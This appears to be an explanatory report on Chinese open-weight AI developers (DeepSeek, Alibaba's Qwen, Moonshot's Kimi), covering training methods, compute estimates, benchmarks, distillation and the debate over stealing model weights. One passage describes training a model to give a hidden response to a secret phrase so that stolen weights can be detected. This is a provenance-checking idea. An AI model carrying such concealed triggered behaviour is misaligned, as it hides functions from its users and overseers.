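# Chinese open-weight AI developers beyond DeepSeek: are many labs near the frontier, and how far behind are they?

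## The claim about Chinese AI developers and what would support it

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. On 26 December 2024 it released V3, a large language model, which is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict how text continues and can then answer questions or write code. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it built by training V3 to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek published the weights of both models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and a model is called open-weight if anyone may download its weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their strongest models.

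R1 performed nearly as well as o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had shown a few months earlier, and this alarmed investors. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.

DeepSeek's low training cost, engineering skill and obscurity were decent reasons to think it was an exception. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million, on 2,048 Nvidia chips. Maginative's *DeepSeek V3 achieves frontier AI performance at a fraction of the cost* quoted a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called this "a joke of a budget" and noted that such ability was supposed to take closer to 16,000 chips. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* judged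 that only three to five other labs in the world had done DeepSeek's engineering tricks well. Few people outside the field had heard of the company, which was financed by its hedge fund and had sought no outside investment. Specialists were less surprised. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that keen analysts had followed DeepSeek early on and that AI scientists already knew some of its methods, which is weak evidence against its success being a freak event.

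The rival claim is that many Chinese labs can do what DeepSeek did. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, from startups such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai to large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, goes further, claiming that dozens of companies have competitive models and that China therefore has no single point of failure.

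The number of Chinese labs near the frontier depends a good deal on the measure used. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare their answers. On 4 December 2025, according to the Stanford brief, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above gpt-oss-120b, the highest-ranked American open-weight model. Fifteen of the 22 came from Alibaba and DeepSeek. The brief also reports scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages results over several benchmarks. Of the 21 Chinese releases with a score on that index, only three beat gpt-oss-120b, two from Alibaba and one from Moonshot AI.

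gpt-oss-120b was not at the frontier either, meaning the best performance of any publicly known model at a given date. In this report, a model is near-frontier if it matches the frontier as it stood less than about a year earlier. The claim worth testing is that several Chinese labs have each trained a near-frontier language model. Gul's count of dozens is looser because it includes firms that merely maintain a model family, and one of the prominent examples, ByteDance's Seedance, generates video.

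### The argument about stolen weights

The number of labs near the frontier matters for security as well as for business. A model's weights are stored in a file that a thief could copy. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* warns that a single stolen file could let an adversary match trillions of dollars of spending and decades of work. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, interviewed Nevo, the head of a study of weight security at RAND, a US research organisation. He estimated that a thief would save at least hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025.

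Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, states the objection in order to answer it: if DeepSeek could replicate o1 for a few million dollars, how much can the weights matter? Spelled out, with a premise that usually stays unspoken, the objection runs:

1. Several rivals of the leading American companies train near-frontier models themselves, so the failure of any one of them would change little.
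2. They reach the level of a given American model within months.
3. Stolen weights are worth to a rival only the time until it has a model as good of its own.
4. Therefore security measures that postpone a theft gain little.

Suppose a rival needs L months to match a new model by its own efforts, a thief would get the weights after t months under present security, and better security adds d months. If t is less than L, better security keeps the model from the rival for an extra min(d, L − t) months. With L = 7 and t = 1, delaying the theft by three months keeps the model from the rival for three more months, while delaying it by two years does so for only six. The rival's own progress therefore limits how much better security can help, but short delays still have value.

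Premise 2 has some official support. Lawfare reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026. Premise 3 is more open to objection. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee accepts it for the resale of stolen models, which add little if open-weight models are a couple of months behind, but makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. If such a model made research five times faster, a thief who held it for six months would get two and a half years' worth of research done. Nevo makes an exception for misuse, because someone who wants to do harm with a model does not care that a better one will exist in a few months. For misuse, L is the time until somebody publishes equally capable weights, so the argument depends on rivals both building such models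 and publishing their weights.

Even the word "little" is disputable. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts closed models' lead at about six months and treats those months as time to give warning and prepare. Brundage himself replies that some weights will always be worth guarding, such as those that cost billions of dollars to produce.

*DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* makes the reverse argument, that American labs will probably fail to stop China from stealing their models and secrets, so the strength of China's own industry makes less difference than people think. Each argument treats one route to a strong model, theft or domestic development, as redundant because the other is open. Accepting both arguments doesn't justify ignoring both routes at once.

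### How developers make these models

A program that predicts the rent of a flat as *a* × area + *b* has two weights, *a* and *b*, and training it means finding values that fit known rents. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them, about one in eighteen, for any given token (a word or piece of a word), so it takes much less computation to train and run than its size suggests. This design is called a **mixture of experts**. V3's layers contain sets of 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them to process each token, alongside shared experts that process every token, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes.

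**Pretraining** is the first and usually the largest stage. Given "The capital of France is", the model should assign a high probability to "Paris". The training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make "Paris" more likely, then repeats the process on more text. V3 processed 14.8 trillion tokens this way, which took 2.664 million chip-hours.

**Post-training** teaches the resulting model to follow instructions, use tools or reason. For V3 it took only about 5,000 chip-hours. R1 got much more of it, mostly reinforcement learning, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method. The model writes 16 answers to one maths question. Each answer earns 1 if its final result is right and 0 if it is wrong, leaving aside a reward for format. The procedure then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by its standard deviation. If four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and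 the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right answer scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned this way without any human-written solutions, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs or judgements of another. DeepSeek had R1 write out solutions and trained smaller models to reproduce them. Distillation requires the original model's answers but not its weights, so a company can distil a competitor's closed model through an ordinary customer account if the competitor does not notice.

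### Four questions in the word "independent"

When people say that Chinese labs reach the frontier independently, or deny it, they may be answering any of four questions.

*Did the lab train its own model?* According to Meinhardt and colleagues, many Chinese labs began by building on Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta. DeepSeek's small distilled models likewise started from the weights of Llama and of Alibaba's Qwen. A lab that only adjusts another developer's weights has not shown that it could produce them, so ten labs that all adjust Qwen are evidence only of Alibaba's ability. The theft argument depends on this distinction because premise 1 concerns rivals who could do without a stolen file. For that argument, independent capability means the ability to train a near-frontier model without another developer's weights.

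*Did it borrow another lab's design?* A lab that copies V3's arrangement of experts still has to do the pretraining. Guarding weights doesn't prevent this copying, and a RAND report finds that design know-how is far harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Labs elsewhere also borrow from Chinese labs, which have developed techniques that are now industry standards, according to USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report from a US congressional commission. Borrowed designs therefore barely weaken the theft argument, but they complicate the count of successful labs. If several labs succeeded because DeepSeek published its methods, their successes share a cause, and they might all slow down if DeepSeek stopped publishing.

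Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's observation that large-scale distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, may partly explain how Chinese labs come near American performance with far less computing power. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) describes the advance of Chinese open-weight models as partly theft. Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate the effect of distillation, and notes that even if DeepSeek partly distilled R1 from o1, R1 still fell short of OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks.

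Locking up the weights does not prevent distillation, so a rival that depends on it can still catch up with a model that is on sale, though it cannot distil one that nobody outside the company can query. If Chinese developers rely heavily on the outputs of American models, the "months" in premise 2 hold for released models but could be much longer for unreleased ones, which Banerjee considers most worth stealing. Of the three questions besides the lab's own training, this one could weaken the argument the most.

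DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 American chips, Nvidia H800s made for the Chinese market under US export controls. V3 is still DeepSeek's own work, but the pace of development depends on chip supply. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gives the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. Chinese chips may reduce this dependence, since Gul reports that the delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on them. Chip supply also limits what someone can do with a stolen model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if models come to rely on heavy computation each time they answer, running a stolen one at scale would cost far more than training it did. A chip shortage would then slow rivals who train their own models and also reduce the value of stolen weights.

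### What outsiders can check

Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model, run it on their own servers and test it on a held-out benchmark, whose questions the developer has never seen. They can test the identical file again a year later. Such independent testing is valuable because, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that many leading models performed differently under it than in their developers' own reports. The file also shows the model's size and architecture.

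Publishing a model's weights even helps show whose model it is. Researchers can compare the weights with those of other open-weight models. Only the owner of a closed model can compare its weights with the published ones, but Banerjee suggests an easy way to check. The owner trains its model to give a hidden response to a secret phrase, then types the phrase into the suspect model. Further training might erase that response, so its absence wouldn't prove that the weights weren't stolen, but a lab that published stolen weights would still be giving their owner the evidence.

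*DeepSeek-R1* says that V3 was pretrained on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It adds that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek had not set out to include. Outsiders cannot confirm either claim from the weights. The second claim also suggests that for anyone who trains on the recent web, distilling is hard to separate from not distilling.

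Claims about computing power and cost are only slightly easier to check. DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost of $5.576 million is about 2.79 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A rough calculation suggests that the hours are plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). Spread over the reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or roughly a third of an H800's peak speed at 16-bit precision, which is normal for a well-run lab. But the hours and the token count both come from DeepSeek, and this calculation cannot show how much computing went into earlier research and trial runs, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* expressly excludes from the cost.

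## Alibaba's Qwen models, 2024 to 2026

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, was training large language models well before DeepSeek became famous. It released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, three months before V3. In *The ATOM Report*, a survey of who makes and uses open-weight models, Lambert and Brand (2026) describe Qwen2.5's release as the pivotal moment in Qwen's rise over Meta's Llama. The largest open version, Qwen2.5-72B, has 72 billion parameters (weights) and uses all of them on every token. Alibaba trained it on about 18 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as for V3, its pretraining took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice as many as V3's.

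Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 were of similar quality. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained versions of both, and Qwen2.5-72B scored higher on five of 15 benchmarks. Alibaba's own staff made the comparison, but they reported that their older model trailed on the other ten. So Alibaba could already train a model nearly as good as V3, though it needed much more computation.

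The table lists Alibaba's main releases. In a name such as Qwen3-235B-A22B, "235B" means 235 billion total parameters and "A22B" means 22 billion active ones. Apache 2.0 is a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model.

| Model | Released | Total / active parameters | Training tokens, where published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 72B / 72B | 7 trillion | Alibaba's own |
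| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 72B / 72B | 18 trillion | Alibaba's own |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235B / 22B | 36 trillion | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February 2026 | 397B / 17B | – | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Spring 2026 | 27B / 27B | – | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | – | – | Weights closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4T / 95B | – | Custom, text-only version |
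| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 27B / 27B | – | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4T / – | – | Weights closed |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | 35B / 3B | – | Apache 2.0 |

### How Alibaba trained Qwen3

Older Qwen models produced much of the text used to train Qwen3. According to Yang and colleagues, a version of Qwen2.5 that reads images transcribed a large stock of PDF documents, and the standard Qwen2.5 then cleaned up the transcripts. Qwen2.5 and its maths and coding variants also wrote trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code. Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety, and trained small models on different mixtures of the data to find which worked best.

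Pretraining then had three stages. In the first, the model processed over 30 trillion tokens in 119 languages, in passages of 4,096 tokens. The second added about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens, with more science, code and reasoning. The third used hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly from long documents, in passages of 32,768 tokens to teach the model to handle long inputs. The rule of thumb gives about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations for the flagship, about 45% more than V3. By Alibaba's figures, the flagship beat V3 on 14 of the 15 benchmarks after pretraining.

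Post-training had four stages:

1. Alibaba collected problems in maths, coding, logic and science whose answers it could check. Qwen2.5-72B threw out those it could solve without reasoning at length. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, wrote several solutions to each remaining problem, and Qwen3 learned from a small selection of the good ones.
2. Qwen3 practised on 3,995 further problems by reinforcement learning, with the same group-average method that DeepSeek used for R1. The flagship's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 training steps.
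3. Alibaba trained the model on a mixture of reasoned and direct answers, so that users could switch reasoning on and off.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, such as using tools and keeping to a format. Fixed rules graded some answers and Qwen2.5-72B graded others against a reference answer. For open-ended requests, a model trained on human preferences gave the marks.

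The last two stages made Qwen3 more useful but slightly worse at hard problems. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the score on an in-house test of tool use rose from 63.3 to 85.5, while the AIME score fell from 83.8 to 81.4. In Alibaba's tests, the finished flagship was roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1. It scored higher than o1 on LiveBench, a mixed benchmark (77.1 against 75.7), but lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.1 against 78.0).

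Every helper model that Yang and colleagues name in this process is Alibaba's own. A developer needs decent models for reading documents, writing code and grading answers before it can work this way, and Alibaba had most of them in 2024. Alibaba also released its first QwQ reasoning model that year, before DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek itself used Alibaba models to make its small distilled models.

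Alibaba still relied partly on other labs' work for Qwen3. DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning method in 2024, one of many techniques that labs share, and QwQ-32B came out after R1. A technical report also cannot rule out that Alibaba trained on the outputs of American models, as American companies allege of several Chinese labs. But the theft argument is about whether a lab can pretrain a strong model without another developer's weights, and the evidence that Alibaba did so is about as strong as a company's own account can provide.

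There is less evidence for 2026. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max without a technical report, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. The downloadable file does show the design. Qwen's model card describes 92 layers, three-quarters of which use a less compute-intensive form of attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens). Each layer has 512 experts, twice as many as in V3. For each token, the model uses ten experts selected by the router, plus a shared one.

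### How large Qwen models train small ones

Only two of the eight Qwen3 models went through all four stages of post-training. The other six, which were smaller, learned from those two by distillation. Each small model first learned to reproduce answers written by the larger models. It then wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that a larger model gave to each possible next token.

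Suppose the student model has written "7 × 8 =" and assigns a probability of 60% to "56" and 40% to "54", while the teacher model assigns 99% and 1%. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. This method corrects the student at every token, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable problems gives one score for the whole answer.

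Distillation took about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning did. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.0 on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 in 17,920 chip-hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4 in 1,800. The test covered only maths and coding problems. The 1,800 hours also exclude the compute used to make the teacher, so only developers who already have a strong model can make this saving.

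It also takes more access than a customer normally gets. The first step needs only the teacher's written answers, but the second needs its probabilities over all possible tokens, which sellers of closed models rarely provide. Anyone with the weights can compute those probabilities, so stolen weights would let a rival train its own models more cheaply, even if it never offered the stolen model to customers.

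Alibaba later used distillation well beyond these six models. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two steps, with Qwen3 models as teachers, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists distillation as the second of three post-training stages for models that read images. One strong teacher can lead to many releases, so leaderboards that count releases, such as the one on which Alibaba and DeepSeek had 15 of 22 places, count the same success many times.

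### Are the small models really that good?

In spring 2026 Alibaba announced that Qwen3.6-27B beat Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, its open flagship from February, on all major coding benchmarks. Willison (2026), in *111 posts tagged “ai-in-china”*, gives the file sizes as 807 gigabytes for the older model and 55.6 for the newer one, so the new model fits in about 7% of the memory. It doesn't take less computation per token, though, because it uses all of its 27 billion parameters, while the older model uses 17 billion.

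Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index run by Artificial Analysis, an outside tester. That matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point behind both Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and a version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. Willison called the model "truly astonishing". Alibaba's closed flagship from May, Qwen3.7-Max, scored 47 on the same index.

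Part of this must be real, because distillation is a known way to improve small models and Alibaba's pretraining had been improving too. Before any post-training, the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters roughly equalled Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Part of it also comes from reasoning for longer. Willison found that Qwen3.8-27B "defaults to wildly overthinking things", and writing very long chains of reasoning uses up some of the computation that a small model saves.

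Training towards known tests is the less welcome explanation. A developer can do this without cheating, by choosing practice tasks that resemble popular benchmarks. Its scores on those benchmarks will then rise faster than its models' general ability. The best evidence comes from Alibaba itself and concerns the larger Qwen models. Qwen's model card compares Qwen3.7-Max with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on two tests of software engineering. On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3.7-Max scores 60.6 and Opus 4.8 scores 69.2. On DeepSWE, the scores are 21.6 and 59.0, a gap more than four times as wide.

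Three months later Qwen3.8-Max scored 56.6 on DeepSWE, and Qwen4-Max has since reached 75.7, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. But a similar gap has opened on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Qwen3.8-Max had slightly outscored Opus 4.8 on version 2.1, but on version 4.0 Qwen4-Max scored 48.5, against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026).

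These figures may have an innocent explanation. Nearly all the strong models scored around 85 on the old Terminal-Bench, so it could no longer separate them, and a harder version would reveal existing differences. The jump on DeepSWE may reflect better training for long tasks. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) reports that Alibaba expanded the reinforcement learning to about 4,000 practice environments, some with tasks lasting several days. Still, Kimi K3.1 did well on the new Terminal-Bench, so the test isn't too hard for all Chinese labs. Qwen's scores on established benchmarks probably overstate its models' abilities somewhat, and the same is probably true of the small models, which learn from the large ones. Since the weights of Qwen3.8-27B are public, anyone could check by testing it on problems written after August 2026.

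### Closed, open and closed again

Alibaba built its reputation on open-weight models, but for most of this period it kept the weights of its best models private. It started the Max line in January 2025 and sold access to those models, while releasing the weights of smaller ones. Qwen3.7-Max, launched in May 2026, also had closed weights.

Two months later Alibaba changed course, previewing Qwen3.8-Max and promising to release its weights. According to NDTV, Alibaba ranked the model second only to Anthropic's Fable 5. The full model launched at the start of August. eWeek's *Alibaba Launches 2.4 Trillion-Parameter Qwen3.8-Max for Autonomous AI Tasks* (2026) said the weights would follow the next week, and Alibaba published them that month. The 2.4-trillion-parameter model was the first Max model that anyone could download. It scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above Claude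 Opus 4.8 and two below Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

The downloadable version handles only text, while Alibaba's paid service also accepts images and video. The downloadable version's licence requires large businesses to credit Qwen, and companies earning more than $50 million a year from model hosting or coding assistants built on it must negotiate separate terms.

It is unclear why Alibaba opened the model. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom Willison cites, suspects that Alibaba was influenced by a speech in which Xi Jinping urged more open source and sharing. Competition is a simpler possible motive, since Moonshot AI and Z.ai had been taking turns leading the open models while Alibaba withheld the weights of its best ones. On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, also with 2.4 trillion parameters, but did not release its weights. Among the Max models, only 3.8 had ever been open, although Stan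 contrasts the closed release with earlier Qwen flagships.

TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported that smaller Qwen4 models would follow as open releases. The first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on 4 December. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for local use with about 3 billion active parameters. Qwen's download page lists 57 billion total parameters rather than 35 billion, probably because that count includes extra lookup tables for short sequences of tokens.

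Withholding a flagship model's weights doesn't weaken the claim that Alibaba can build one, but outsiders need the weights to check it. Withholding matters more for misuse, because the theft argument depends on somebody publishing equally capable weights. The record suggests that such weights follow after a short delay. Alibaba withheld Qwen3.7-Max in May, and by August anyone could download Qwen3.8-27B, which scored five points higher and fits on a good laptop.

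### Popularity and ability

Qwen is the most downloaded family of open-weight models. Lambert and Brand count 942.1 million downloads by March 2026, almost twice as many as Llama and about four-fifths of the total for all Chinese developers. Download counts do not measure how good the models are.

Most of those downloads are of small models. Across all developers, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as six other organisations combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Moonshot AI. Models this small are not near the frontier. Any request for the file also counts as a download, so a company that copies a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds fewer downloads than an automated software test that fetches the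 model every night.

Open models rank differently by usage than by downloads. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models, DeepSeek accounted for 31.1% of the tokens processed by the leading open models in January 2026, and Xiaomi for 27.2%. Qwen leads in downloads partly because Alibaba releases models in many sizes, whereas DeepSeek concentrates on large ones.

Scientists' choices are also a poor guide to ability. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for papers that used language models as research tools or studied them. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of models, 22.0% used Qwen and 4.0% used Anthropic's Claude. Researchers have reasons besides ability to choose Qwen. They can download it free, run it on their own machines and modify it, and many also pick what is common around them.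 After adjustment for other factors, Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37.1% of papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation and 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China.

Qwen's popularity can make Chinese AI look broader than it is. In February 2026, 69% of the new adapted models that Lambert and Brand tracked started from Qwen's weights. All of those models depend on Alibaba's pretraining, no matter how many developers made them.

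## Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K1.5 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a start-up founded in Beijing in 2023, pretrains its own Kimi models rather than building on Qwen. In July 2026 it released the largest open-weight model up to that time.

Moonshot released its reasoning model K1.5 within days of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, but did not publish the weights. According to *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the model handles both text and images, and Moonshot used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* treats K1.5 and R1 together as successors to OpenAI's o1. Neither lab had time to learn its method from the other's release, so K1.5 is decent evidence that at least two Chinese labs could follow o1's approach by early 2025.

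| Model | Released | Total / active parameters | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1.5 | January 2025 | – | Reasoning through reinforcement learning |
| K2 | July 2025 | 1.04T / 32B | New base model, open weights |
| K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 1T / 32B | Long reasoning, on K2's base |
| K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 1T / 32B | Further pretraining on text and images |
| K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 1T / 32B | Fewer false statements |
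| K3 | 16 July 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | New architecture and new base model |
| K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | More reinforcement learning on K3 |

The dates for K2.5, K2.6 and K3 come from *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of whether models can recognise AI writing. The open models in the table appear to be built on only two base models, K2 and K3. The European Open Source AI Index lists K2's base model as the starting point for K2 Thinking, and Moonshot also built K2.5 from it.

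According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) model card, the company built K2.5 by training K2's base on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, nearly as many as it had used to train K2. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) recommends mixing in a small share of images from early in training, whereas other labs add them to a finished text model.

### Keeping K2's training stable

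Good training text is scarce, so Moonshot designed K2 to learn more from each token, partly by changing the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights after each batch of text. Most labs used AdamW, which sets the size of each weight's adjustment separately, but Moonshot used Muon, which works on a whole matrix of weights at once. Muon keeps a running sum of recent gradients, which show how to change the weights to reduce the error, and rescales that sum so that no single direction of change dominates the update. *Kimi K2* (2025), the model's technical report, cites earlier experiments in which Muon substantially outperformed AdamW with the same computation and data.

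On larger models, Muon caused trouble in the attention layers. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token. The dot product of one token's query and another's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, is called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into shares of attention that add up to one. Two tokens with logits of 2 and 1 get 73% and 27% of the attention. If the logits are 200 and 100, the first token gets practically all of it, and the head can no longer blend information from both.

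Under Muon, the logits kept growing, and in a trial model with 53 billion total and 9 billion active parameters, the largest soon passed 1,000. At that level, the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, often jumps. Sometimes the model never recovers, and the developer has to go back to an earlier copy.

Moonshot found the existing remedies inadequate. One is to cap the logits just before softmax, but the dot products underneath can still grow. Another is to normalise the queries and keys, but K2 uses a compressed form of attention, taken from DeepSeek-V3, that never writes out the full keys when the model is running. Moonshot therefore added a step called QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights themselves:

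1. Muon updates all the weights as usual.
2. For each head, the training program looks up the largest logit in the current batch, *S*, which it has already computed.
3. If *S* is 100 or less, the program leaves the head alone. If *S* is higher, it computes γ = 100 / *S*.
4. It multiplies the head's query weights and its key weights by √γ each, which multiplies the logits by γ.

If a head's largest logit is 400, γ is 0.25 and the program halves the head's query and key weights. The same pair of tokens would then give a logit of 100. All heads share the part of the keys that encodes a token's position, so shrinking it for one head would disturb the others. Moonshot leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the corresponding query weights by the full γ instead. MuonClip is Moonshot's name for Muon combined with QK-Clip.

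In K2's training, the largest logit quickly rose to the cap of 100 and stayed there, then began to fall on its own after about 30% of the steps. *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (charles2530, 2025), a guide to the report, adds from its appendix that 12.7% of heads needed clipping at least once in the first 70,000 steps, and none did after that. This matches the 30% figure, since training on 15.5 trillion tokens at 67 million per step takes about 231,000 steps.

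Moonshot published K2's unsmoothed training loss for every step except the very beginning, and the curve has no spikes. Moonshot trained K2 with QK-Clip and did no full-size run without it, so the curve cannot show how much the clipping helped.

Another developer's experience suggests that QK-Clip is useful but needs adapting. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a different model, describes using it against the same growth in logits. Several heads in that model share one set of key weights, and in early experiments the clipping shrank those weights faster than training could restore them, until they approached zero. The developers had to divide the shrinking differently between queries and keys.

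### What else went into K2

Moonshot also had a language model rewrite some of the training text. Moonshot tested this on an early version of K2 with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.8% accuracy, while one pass over ten different rewrites gave 28.9%. In the real training run, Moonshot rewrote each collection of text at most twice.

Moonshot chose to use many experts after small-scale experiments showed that adding more kept lowering the loss, even with the number of active experts fixed. To reach the same loss, a model that used one in eight of its experts per token needed 1.69 times as much computation as a model that used one in 48. K2 therefore has 384 experts per layer and uses eight of them for each token, plus a shared one.

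By the usual rule of thumb, K2's pretraining took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than DeepSeek's V3. Moonshot used Nvidia H800s, as DeepSeek did. Moonshot also borrowed much of V3's design, but K2 has half as many attention heads and 50% more experts, so its weights cannot be a lightly adjusted copy of V3's.

Moonshot focused its post-training on agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. It collected more than 3,000 real tools and had models invent over 20,000 more. Simulated users then gave K2-style agents tasks to complete with these tools, and a judge model kept only the successful attempts as training examples. For programming, Moonshot replaced the simulation with real environments that ran and tested the code, and it could run more than 10,000 of them at once. For tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing, K2 learned to judge its own answers against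 written criteria. Moonshot says that K1.5 and other in-house models wrote the candidate answers for the first stage of post-training.

By Moonshot's measurement, K2 scored 65.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Claude 4 Opus scored 72.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 54.6, and DeepSeek's updated V3 scored 38.8. None of the four models reasoned at length before answering.

### CAISI's evaluation of K2 Thinking

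CAISI tested K2 Thinking in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved. CVE-Bench and Cybench test cybersecurity skills, the two MMLU variants and GPQA test knowledge, and the last two columns cover mathematics competitions.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench | SWE-bench Verified | MMLU-Pro | MMMLU | GPQA | SMT 2025 | OTIS-AIME 2025 |
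|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 | 56.2 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 93.1 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 54.8 | 89.0 | 82.2 | 79.3 | 86.2 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 44.6 | 89.0 | 81.9 | 81.3 | 87.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 25.4 | 87.5 | 82.7 | 72.6 | 75.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 89.8 | 87.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 66.7 | 90.2 | 83.8 | 78.8 | 82.2 | 66.7 |
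| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 | 42.6 | 85.5 | 77.7 | 71.2 | 82.3 | 72.9 |

K2 Thinking beat Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics competitions, and beat GPT-5 on one of them. It trailed both American models on all three tests of cyber skills and software engineering. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which fits most of the table, although the gain on CVE-Bench was almost 14 points.

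CAISI's SWE-bench figures are lower than the developers' own. K2 Thinking scored 56.2, nearly ten points below the score Moonshot reported for the plain K2 in July. Opus 4 also scored about six points below the figure in Moonshot's chart, so much of the drop must come from CAISI's test conditions.

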